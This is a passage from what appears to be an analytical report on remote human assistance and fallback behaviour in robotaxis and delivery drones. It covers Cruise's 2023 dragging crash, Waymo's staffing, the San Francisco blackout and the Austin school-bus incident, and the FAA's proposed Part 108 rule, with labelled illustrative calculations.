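A much simpler mechanism, the car's monitoring of itself for malfunctions, ended the dragging. Cruise's cars had five levels of degraded operation, from finishing the shift as normal to stopping in the lane. The pedestrian's body was holding the car back, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The car treated this as a malfunction and stopped, without identifying a person underneath. Quinn Emanuel wrote that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues that the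 car could otherwise have driven up to another 100 feet (30 m) looking for a place to pull over.

### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona. Koopman, who merged the timelines in the two investigations, found that the assistants connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Cruise later told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the car had started moving again on its own and that the assistants gave their input after the final stop. The car thus escalated the crash to a person, but it stopped for only about a twentieth of a second and moved again without waiting for an answer.

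The assistants had good evidence that something serious had happened. In an internal Cruise interview quoted by Quinn Emanuel, one described the pedestrian being flung onto the hood and added, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them.

Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision is justified, despite public pressure to keep traffic moving. His *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. This is plausible, since a person who had just seen and heard the impact would probably have kept the car still.

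A remote assistant who thought the crash was minor might still have approved the pullover. Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor because remote assistance had described it as a "minor collision", and nobody has explained why remote assistance described it that way.

The assistants' knowledge was also slow to reach anyone else. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Arriving rescuers had to ask the assistants, through the car's communication link, to keep the car still. At 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, an engineer looked through the remote centre's data and told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian underneath.

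### The suspension and the recall

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere. The DMV said that the car's behaviour raised doubts that Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had not disclosed the pullover at a meeting on 3 October. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's staff had tried to show the DMV the full video over a poor internet connection, and did not point out the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then.

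On 7 November, Cruise recalled the collision detection software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the defect could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise wrote a software update and said it would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

The update changed how the car chose between the two responses, but Cruise's description of it includes no requirement for a person to approve a pullover. The recall therefore corrected a known error in the fallback without adding a human check that might catch others.

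### How many people stood behind each car

In autumn 2023, the New York Times' *G.M.’s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023), as quoted in the blog post *Robotaxi Economics* (2023), reported that Cruise had 400 cars and 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Two people familiar with the operations told the newspaper that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles.

Vogt responded in an online forum that the cars were receiving remote assistance 2–4% of the time. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes his comment, along with figures that Cruise spokesperson Tiffany Testo gave to CNBC. Testo said that the cars had a remote assistance session every four to five miles, and that there was one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. She said that the cars often asked for help before it was certain they would need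 it, and that assistants advised them on the route without controlling them.

The newspaper's 1.5 workers per car and Cruise's one assistant per 15 to 20 cars are compatible. Staffing one post around the clock takes about four people working 40 hours a week, so Cruise's ratio implies 0.2 to 0.3 assistants on the payroll for each car. Most of the 1.5 workers presumably did other jobs, such as cleaning, charging and retrieving cars. *Robotaxi Economics* treats the 1.5 workers as remote drivers and concludes that they would cost more than the taxi drivers they replaced. Cruise's figures do not support this.

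Vogt saw little to gain from cutting remote assistance further. He wrote that 2–4% was "low enough already" and that having people review certain situations was useful. When an interviewer asked whether Cruise could one day remove remote human oversight, he answered "Why?", according to The Drive's *Self-Driving Cars May Always Need Human Attention, Cruise CEO Says*.

Requiring a human answer after every collision with a possible pedestrian would have added very little to the assistants' workload, so labour costs do not explain why the car moved without one. Quinn Emanuel describes the crash as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. At one session every four to five miles, assistants would handle at least a million routine requests over that distance.

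### A fallback that shares the fault

Cruise designed the pullover to reduce risk by taking the car out of traffic after a crash. But the decision to pull over depended on the same sensors, object tracking and map as ordinary driving, and the pedestrian's position just before impact had made her hard for the software to track.

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's perception goes badly wrong on one trip in 10,000, and that an independent fallback fails one time in 100. Both would fail on one trip in a million. If a tenth of the perception errors also mislead the fallback, both fail on about one trip in 92,000, or 11 times as often. Even a fallback that never failed for any other reason would fail with the perception system on one trip in 100,000. Reducing the errors they share could therefore prevent far more joint failures than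 perfecting the rest of the fallback.

The wheel-speed check avoided the shared error because it did not depend on locating the pedestrian, but it took effect only after the car had been dragging her for about four seconds. A remote assistant is partly independent of the software, relying on the car's own cameras but interpreting the pictures differently. Exponent found that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible in a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

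Waiting for a person also carries risk, because a car stopped in a live lane is a hazard. After a collision that only dents a bumper, it is usually better for everyone if the car moves aside at once. According to Smart Cities Dive, Cruise had faced complaints about stranded cars and interference with emergency vehicles almost from the start of its service in 2022. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the decision to have cars move without waiting. He also acknowledges in his article on remote drivers that the more readily cars signal for help, the more staff an operator needs to handle sudden surges in requests.

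These are good reasons to keep the wait short, but weak reasons to skip it when somebody may be under the car. Stopping in a city lane for half a minute adds a small risk, while moving the car could maim or kill. An operator could limit the wait to such cases. Cruise's software had already grouped whatever it hit with pedestrians, so a rule to wait for a person's answer after any such collision would have kept the car still, despite the errors about the impact and the map. Waymo now has a specialised team in the United States that it says manages its procedures after collisions.

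### What became of Cruise

Vogt resigned in November 2023. In December, Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees (Axios, 2024, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*). The company later returned to the road with people in its cars. By October 2024, it had moved the safety driver to the passenger seat in some Houston tests (Mathews, 2024, *GM’s Cruise has removed humans from the driver’s seat*). That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, and it later absorbed Cruise's technical work into its driver-assistance programme. Cruise's staffing ratios therefore describe one fleet in 2023, and no robotaxi uses its collision software today.

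## Waymo's remote assistants: staffing, a blackout and a wrong answer

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for more than 3,000 robotaxis, a fleet over three times the number of robotaxis Cruise recalled in 2023. People outside the company rarely notice this arrangement, but it failed in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut caused many cars to send requests for help at once. It failed again in Austin three weeks later, when an assistant gave a car a wrong answer about a school bus.

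### From question to answer

A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous. According to Waymo's letter to Markey of 17 February 2026, a car may also send one as an added precaution when it could confidently continue alone. Software assigns the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, while others require the assistant to provide a path around an obstacle.

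The car keeps control of the driving while it waits, and it usually resolves the question itself before the assistant replies. Otherwise the assistant answers, on average within seconds, and the car checks the advice against its own view of the road. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. After replying, the assistant returns to a shared pool, so their next request may come from a different car in a different city.

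About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes roughly 300 people on 40-hour weeks. The specialists who deal with collisions, police and towing all work in the United States. A signal takes about 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 0.25 seconds if the centre is abroad. Such delays would matter to someone steering a car remotely, but they hardly matter when an assistant is answering whether a road is closed.

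Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, but the letter does not include the weight given to each. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain before answering live requests again.

A remote assistant has less influence after a collision. An alert should reach a person in about a tenth of a second, but Waymo designed its cars to pull over "with or without" that person's confirmation. The Cruise car also moved before anyone answered, and Waymo mentions no exception in its letter for a collision that may have left someone under the car.

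The American specialists also have a tool that prompts a car stopped in a fast lane to creep on to the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h) with the steering at a fixed angle. This could greatly shorten the time a car stands in a dangerous place, but by February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training.

### The number no company will give

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants help the cars, his office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Only Waymo had assistants abroad. Tesla was unusual in letting its assistants take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

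Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is uninformative because its cars request help with things they could resolve on their own, and they resolve most of them before a person responds. This objection is reasonable, since a car that requests help often may be more cautious than one that seldom does, and ranking companies by requests per mile could favor the less cautious car. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan. Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret too, though it would have avoided most of this problem.

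The staffing figures give only a rough upper limit on how often assistants answer the cars' requests. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week in February 2026. If each answer took 30 seconds and 70 assistants worked without a pause, they could give 1.4 million answers a week, or one every 2.8 miles. The true rate must be lower, but the figures are consistent with either one answer every five miles or one every fifty.

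Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling and plans to adjust its staffing accordingly, but its fleet has grown since the letter. It had nearly 3,900 cars by June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo provided 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone that September, a state record, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, each would cover 56 cars instead of 43. The assistants would be no busier if each car sent roughly a quarter fewer requests.

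### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But in some cases a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

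In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic signals go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because some of its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume, and answers take longer. |
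| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars. |
| Next day | Service resumes, except in areas still without power. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a stop needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the other cars by hand. Waymo notes that the count includes stops with other causes, such as congestion.

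Waymo had at first treated the figures as confidential. At a commission conference on 9 January, its representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the count three weeks later.

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. This comes from a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, of a hearing that a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held on 2 March. SFCTA also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars, since there were only 829 cars in the area.

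The overload also affected the hotline that Waymo runs for emergency crews. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). California law has since set a 30-second limit for reaching a person on such a line. Patrick Rabbitt of the city's fire department said that even when firefighters get through, remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so the crew has to do it. Emergency workers moved two cars that night. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, and other officials complained that this makes emergency workers "default roadside assistance".

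Waymo's representatives apologised at the hearing. They would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic, when the company would have more capacity for emergencies, or how many assistants it had per car. The last refusal was odd, since two weeks earlier Waymo had published its fleet size and the number of assistants on duty.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. By Waymo's timeline, the cars coped for the first five hours, so the noon outage alone was a weak reason to stop. But after requests surged, the company took almost an hour to suspend rides, while every waiting car added to the congestion.

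### How a busy pool turns into a standstill

An illustrative calculation shows why a pool of assistants can go from mostly idle to overwhelmed. Waymo published the figures of 3,000 cars and 70 assistants, but the question rate and the 30 seconds per answer are invented.

On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour that needs an answer. Answering these 3,000 hourly requests takes 1,500 minutes, which keeps 25 assistants busy and leaves 45 free.

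Suppose a problem affects the whole fleet, so that each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving and stands still until it gets an answer. If all the cars got instant answers, they would send about 18,000 requests an hour, but the assistants can answer at most 8,400. A queue builds up until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 8,400 requests an hour. A car that is driving sends six an hour, so 1,400 cars are driving and 1,600 are not. Assistants are dealing with 70 of the stopped cars, and the other 1,530 are waiting.

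The average wait follows from the time that one car takes to go through a full cycle of driving, waiting and getting an answer. With N cars, A assistants, t minutes per answer and D minutes of driving between questions, an overloaded pool produces an average wait of

W = N × t / A − D − t.

Here that is 3,000 × 0.5 / 70 − 10 − 0.5, or about 11 minutes.

By the same formula, the pool can answer without making cars wait as long as each car drives for at least 21 minutes between questions. Questions can become almost three times as frequent as on the ordinary day before anyone outside notices. At six times the ordinary frequency, half the fleet is stopped in the road, waiting for answers.

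The operator can hire more people, have the cars send fewer requests, or take cars off the road. The table compares the results, rounded to allow for requests arriving at random.

| | Average wait | Cars driving | Cars standing in the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 assistants, a question every 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| 140 assistants | under 20 seconds | 2,800 | 200 |
| A question every 20 minutes | about 1 minute | 2,800 | 200 |
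| Half the fleet parked | under 20 seconds | 1,400 | 100 |

Doubling the staff and halving the questions help traffic almost equally, but doubling the staff costs far more. Staffing another 70 posts around the clock would take about 300 more employees, and on an ordinary day 115 of the 140 people on duty would have nothing to do. The company pays only once for a software change that halves the questions, and the change also covers every car added later and reduces the staff needed on ordinary days. An operator will therefore usually choose to reduce the questions, even if it cares about the traffic.

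Parking half the fleet at a depot loses almost no driving, because an overloaded pool of assistants can support only 1,400 moving cars, and it gets the waiting cars off the road. This supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended service sooner. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary, as well as calling in more staff or moving requests to another centre.

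The number of crossings alone cannot explain the San Francisco backlog. If all 7,000 had happened within one hour and each had needed a 30-second answer, they would have occupied 58 assistants, and the cars actually made them over a much longer period. Perhaps answers took far longer than usual, too few assistants held the right certification, or jammed streets led the cars to send many other requests. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, but Waymo has published the number of stops and not the number of requests.

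### Fewer questions at dark signals

Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment and was now refining them to suit its current scale. The cars would receive information about outages and could then cross dark junctions "more decisively". In its January filing, the company described a system for marking a region as blacked out, which reduces requests, and a staff alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the supervisors that the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but he could not say how many people it had added.

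There is a good argument for dropping the question during a known outage. A car may mistake a lit signal for a dark one, for instance because glare hides a red light. In an invented example, one signal in 1,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and the car makes this mistake at one lit signal in 10,000. Over a million signals, about 1,100 seem dark to the car and 100 of those are really lit, so one question in 11 could catch a mistake. In an area where half the signals have failed, about 500,000 seem dark and only 50 of those are really lit. The car then asks about 450 times as many questions, which could catch half as many mistakes.

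By this reasoning, a car with data about the outage can reasonably rely on its own reading of the light. The old check was therefore least useful on the day of the outage, when it did the most damage.

But this argument applies only to errors about the light. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions on 20 December, and a car has to obey an officer whether or not it has detected that the signal is dark. Power may also return to one street before another, and a car that still has the area marked as blacked out will then be more likely to mistake a red light hidden by glare for a dark one. A narrow rule that drops the question at plainly dark signals but keeps it where an officer stands in the junction would save most of the labour without losing these checks.

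The blackout also showed that it matters what a car does when an answer is late. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses its connection to the assistants can drive on and find a suitable place to pull over. Some of the cars in San Francisco had a connection but no answer, and they stayed at the junction. If a car treated a missing answer like a lost connection after a set time, it could clear the junction however many requests were waiting. In the UN talks, the United Kingdom raised this case of a vehicle that expects remote support and does not get it.

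An earthquake would be a harder test, because it could damage roads and mobile networks as well as traffic lights. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should respond to the blackout by requiring some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Marking a region as blacked out would be only a small part of that proof.

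### A wrong answer in Austin

In the blackout, people answered too slowly. In Austin on 12 January 2026, an assistant answered in time and was wrong.

The car had behaved correctly until then. According to the NTSB, which is still investigating the case (HWY26FH007), it was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, and the weather was clear. Four human drivers passed the bus before the assistant's "No" led the Waymo car to proceed, and the driver behind it followed.

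The case supports the view that the human check can be the weak part of the system. If no remote assistant had been available, the car might have stayed stopped until the children were on board. The simple rule for when a check is worthwhile covers only cases where a person catches an error or does nothing, and leaves out those where a person turns a sound decision into a bad one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car asks for help in 10,000 cases and its own decision would be wrong in 100 of them. The assistant corrects 90 of these errors but also overturns 1% of the 9,900 sound decisions, which adds 99 errors. The check therefore raises the total from 100 errors to 109, even before counting the cost of running it. As the car's judgement improves, its assistants have to be more accurate for the check to reduce errors. A company that improves the car but keeps the same check can end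 up adding more errors than it removes without noticing.

This is a reason to treat the two answers differently. The wrong "No" sent the car past children who were boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept it waiting a little longer. Waymo could have a second assistant confirm any answer that releases a car from a possible school bus. If each assistant is wrong once in 100 times and their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000. The gain would be smaller in practice because two people looking at the same poor picture are likely to make some of the same mistakes, but only a few requests would need the extra check.

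Markey's office instead focused on the car, which had followed dangerous advice even though all seven companies had assured the office that their cars would ignore it. The criticism is fair, because the car's ability to refuse advice is supposed to protect the public from an assistant's mistakes, yet this car relied on a one-word answer and drove past two extended stop arms. The office also asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation because the assistant worked in Michigan, and so does a slow connection because both the car and the bus were standing still.

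Human error does not explain the other school bus incidents. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because a defect could cause a car to pass a school bus after initially slowing or stopping. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had already updated every affected car. St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March.

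The NTSB's preliminary account describes a wrong answer only in the 12 January case. The recall describes the passing of buses as a software fault, so a car could pass one without any human error. The Austin incidents therefore don't show that Waymo's cars would obey the law without human intervention.

The case also doesn't show how often assistants get such questions right. When an assistant correctly answers "Yes", the car stays where it is and no school reports a violation, so investigators see only the failures. Waymo could calculate the actual catch rate from its existing logs by counting all the school bus questions and their answers.

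### California's freeway order

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Waymo said the incidents at the construction site caused no collisions or injuries.

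The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. A spokesman told KQED that cars had kept entering work zones despite these restrictions and Waymo's corrective measures (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It was the second time that year that the company had to halt them in California over safety problems. Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these events suggest. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, the company counted 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas.

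Neither the department's public explanation nor Waymo's response mentions remote assistance. The public record therefore does not show whether any of the four cars requested human help, whether an assistant gave a wrong answer or whether an earlier version of the software would have requested help.

Assistants may have had no chance to intervene in the spring incidents, of which Waymo had identified at least 13 by June. According to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026), NHTSA said that a car either failed to detect the closure signs or prioritised avoiding other hazards. A car that has not detected a sign has no reason to request help with it. Even if it does request help, a car travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) covers about 290 metres in the ten seconds that an answer might take, and by then it may already be among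 the construction workers.

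## Delivery drones: return to base and the number of aircraft per pilot

A delivery drone that cannot continue has to stay in the air until it reaches somewhere to land, and its battery limits how long it can wait for help, whereas a robotaxi can usually stop and wait. The drone's usual fallback is to fly home without human approval. Since each drone can do this alone, one pilot can supervise several, which makes each delivery cheaper. But if all the drones run into trouble at once, the pilot has little time for each one.

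### The steps between a problem and the ground

Engineers often describe a drone's fallbacks as a ladder. The drone takes the mildest step that its charge, sensors and motors still allow. The order and the triggers vary between designs, but a typical ladder looks like this:

| Step | Typical triggers | What must still work | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Another aircraft nearby, an occupied delivery spot, a brief loss of the radio link | Positioning, motors, spare charge | Can end the hold |
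| Divert | Bad weather or newly closed airspace ahead | Positioning, motors, a stored map | Can choose another route |
| Return to base | A longer loss of the link, a low battery, a failed delivery | Positioning, motors, enough charge to get home | Can order the return |
| Land at a set place | Too little charge to get home, a closed base | Positioning, motors | Picks the places in advance and collects the drone |
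| Descend at once, under power or by parachute | Bad position data, a failing motor | Height measurement or a parachute | Clears the site and collects the drone |
| Cut power | Loss of control, a drone about to leave its permitted area | The cut-off mechanism | Can order it on some drones |

Zipline, which began by delivering blood in Rwanda, flies long-range fixed-wing drones. They cannot hover, so they circle to hold position, and each carries a parachute. Drones from Wing, a sister company of Google and Waymo, can hover.

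A person can order many of these steps, but none of them can depend on a person, because a lost radio link is one of the triggers. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars waited at junctions until somebody answered their requests. A drone that waited in the air would run out of charge and fall. Designers therefore had to make drones return automatically for safety, regardless of any savings on pilots' wages.

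Bad position data is harder to deal with than a lost link. A drone that cannot determine its position cannot fly home or find its alternative landing place, so it has to come down roughly where it is.

Wind can make the return flight take much longer than the outward flight, and so use more charge. Suppose a drone flies at 50 km/h through the air and delivers a parcel 10 km away with a 20 km/h wind behind it. The outward flight takes about nine minutes and the return 20. If the software is set to allow equal time for both flights, the drone will turn back too late.

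Even a controlled landing can harm people uninvolved in the delivery. In September 2022, a Wing drone in Logan, Australia, followed its fallback and made a precautionary landing on an overhead power line, and about 2,000 customers lost electricity.

### What a higher ratio saves

Early delivery flights needed a pilot near the route and often visual observers, who watched the sky from the ground for other aircraft. Companies have since moved pilots off site or stopped using observers. UPS's drone airline, Flight Forward, planned to move its on-site pilots to a centre in Kentucky and have them run flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio, according to a letter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Daleo, of the aviation magazine *FLYING*, reported that Zipline had permission to fly without visual observers, which could make its service "more scalable and affordable". At Wing,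 pilots in remote centres oversee many flights at once across whole service areas.

The supervision ratio is the number of drones per pilot on duty. In Christiansburg, Virginia, Wing was allowed two drones per pilot when the FAA considered raising the limit to eight. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision*, issued on 17 December 2021, found the change "reasonably supported". Wing expected to use the higher ratio when demand was high and to make up to about 100 flights a day. The document is an environmental review of noise, eagles' nests and historic sites, and it contains no evidence on how well one pilot copes with eight drones in trouble. It also requires Wing to find and secure any drone that comes down, which still takes a person.

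If a pilot costs w dollars an hour, a round trip takes t hours and each pilot always has n drones in the air, the pilot's cost per delivery is

w × t / n.

The table compares the two Christiansburg ratios, first with every pilot fully occupied and then with 100 deliveries spread over a ten-hour day. In both cases, the assumptions are that a pilot costs $40 an hour including benefits and that a round trip takes 20 minutes. The flight time is realistic because the FAA's *Written Re-evaluation of the 2024 Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2025), which covers drone delivery in North Carolina, gives a typical range of 10 to 40 minutes.

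| | Two drones per pilot | Eight drones per pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots always fully occupied | $6.67 | $1.67 |
| 100 deliveries in ten hours | $8.00 (two pilots) | $4.00 (one pilot) |

A saving of $5 matters a lot when the parcel may be a coffee or a sandwich. Margaret Nagle of Wing wrote in October 2025 that the company had made more than 110,000 US deliveries in 90 days (Nagle (2025), in *A rule for the future*). Saving $5 on each of 110,000 deliveries would total $550,000. But a small site saves less than the aircraft-per-pilot ratio implies, because it needs one pilot on duty however few orders arrive. In the second row, quadrupling the ratio only halves the cost.

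Each drone added per pilot also saves less than the one before. Going from two drones per pilot to eight saves up to $5.00 per delivery, while going from eight to 32 saves at most another $1.25. But the number of drones that may need the same pilot at the same moment grows in proportion to the ratio, so the second increase adds more risk for a smaller saving.

### When the whole fleet turns back

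A pilot supervising eight drones can easily handle faults that affect one drone at a time, but a storm, a jammed satellite signal or a faulty software update can affect every drone in an area. If they all return to base, they will be in the same airspace at once and need the same landing pads.

In an invented example, 40 drones arrive together at a base with four pads, and each pad can take one drone a minute. After six minutes, 24 have landed. If the drones arrived with six minutes of charge, the other 16 have to come down somewhere else. With P pads, R minutes of reserve charge and m minutes per landing, a base can take back at most

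P × R / m

drones that arrive together. An operator can keep the number in the air below this limit, carry more reserve charge or spread the returns over several bases. Hiring pilots does not raise the limit.

The number of drones per pilot does matter if the drones need decisions from the pilot. Suppose each returning drone needs 30 seconds of a pilot's attention. A pilot with eight drones can deal with all of them in four minutes. A pilot with 32 needs 16 minutes, so 20 of the drones use up their six minutes of charge before their turn comes. A similar backlog built up in Waymo's pool of remote assistants. A regulator that approves a high ratio is therefore relying on fallbacks that need no decisions from the pilot.

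In July 2023, an operator lost 427 of its 500 drones to wind at a light show in Melbourne. Australia's transport safety investigators found that the wind had exceeded the drones' limits. Display drones collide more easily than delivery drones because they fly much closer together, but a gust front could also hit a whole delivery fleet as it returns to base.

### Two Amazon drones that switched off in the air

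In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Pendleton, Oregon. According to records from the NTSB's investigation, the lidar that measured the drones' height gave wrong readings in light rain before both crashes. The software wrongly registered that the drones had landed and cut power to their propellers at a height of roughly 200 feet (60 m).

An object takes about three and a half seconds to fall that far. In that time, a pilot would have had to notice the fault, understand it and restart the motors. Even a pilot watching only that drone would almost certainly have been too slow, so the number of drones per pilot made no difference here.

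A drone should cut power after it lands, because spinning propellers can injure a customer, but a sensor error could make the MK30 do so in mid-air. Amazon's earlier model had switches on its underside that confirmed contact with the ground, which the MK30 lacked. Amazon rejected the suggestion that the switches would have prevented the crashes. They would at least have given the software evidence independent of the lidar, much as the wheel-speed check in the Cruise crash did not depend on locating the pedestrian.

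Amazon suspended its commercial drone deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them about two months later with updated software. Grounding a fleet is a safe fallback for drones that have not taken off, and someone with a full view of the company's operations can order it. Making that decision is probably a better use of human judgement than trying to regain control of a drone that is already falling.

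### What Part 108 would ask of a person

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, known as Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight, meaning farther away than the pilot can see. It would replace many of the individual waivers and exemptions under which delivery companies now fly. One of these, a 2025 FAA *Certificate of Waiver*, lets a Wing pilot operate more than one small drone at a time.

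The proposal moves responsibility from the pilot to the company. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones and intervene "if necessary". Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) set out the reasoning three months earlier. It includes flight coordinators only where the aircraft's design requires them, and describes a shift of responsibility "from humans to systems and from individuals to organizations", with the operator liable for unsafe outcomes.

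Part 108 would set no fixed number of drones per person, but a company could not give a flight coordinator more drones than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, according to lawyer Sarah Nilsson's summary of the proposal in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025). A delivery company with a permit, the simpler form of approval, could have at most 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) each. Larger fleets would need a certificate, which involves closer scrutiny. The FAA would judge case by case any proposal to fly several drones at once.

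The reference to emergencies is the most important part of this limit. Under a strict reading, a company would have to count how many drones could need the same coordinator in a storm, rather than how many one person can watch on a quiet afternoon. A company whose drones need no human decisions in an emergency could argue for a very high number of drones per coordinator.

Coordinators would also have less control than pilots have had, because they would give high-level commands through the automated system instead of steering. Many operators objected that this rules out traditional piloting, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the public comments (2025). By steering manually, a person can deal with an unforeseen problem that the software has no suitable command for. But manual control is hard to combine with a high ratio of drones to coordinators, because steering one drone takes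 a coordinator's full attention and leaves the other seven unattended.

Drone companies disagree about the loss of the pilot's role. Nagle wrote that Wing welcomes the shift from the pilot to the organisations behind the automated system. DroneUp "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot and wants stricter training for whoever takes over. Wing's position has the merit of placing liability with the company that chooses the software and staffing, rather than with an employee nominally in charge of 30 aircraft. DroneUp's objection is also reasonable, because a pilot who could lose a certificate has a personal reason to refuse an unsafe flight that the employer wants to go ahead.

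Part 108's reporting rules are stronger than the UN's rules for automated cars, which leave out unsafe stops. Drone operators would have to report unplanned and precautionary landings, losses of control or communication, and any flight that causes more than $500 in property damage. The FAA could then see how often the lower steps of the ladder are used. The list does not seem to cover an ordinary return to base, so the reports might not include a drone that often turned back but always got home.

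### A rule still under review

The most disputed provision decides who gives way in the air. Drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position by radio. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to yield to drones in some circumstances, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. This affects automatic returns, which may cross airspace that no one has checked. Pilots of small planes would have to spot drones that are very hard to see, so they would take on some of the drone operator's responsibility for avoiding collisions. Nagle supports the change. DroneUp opposes it and would rather have all crewed aircraft broadcast their position.

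This dispute made the FAA miss a deadline of 1 February 2026 set by President Trump, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. The agency sent a final version to the White House for review on 10 July, but its contents were not public then (Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The aviation news site AVweb reported that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final text may therefore differ from the proposal on any of these points.

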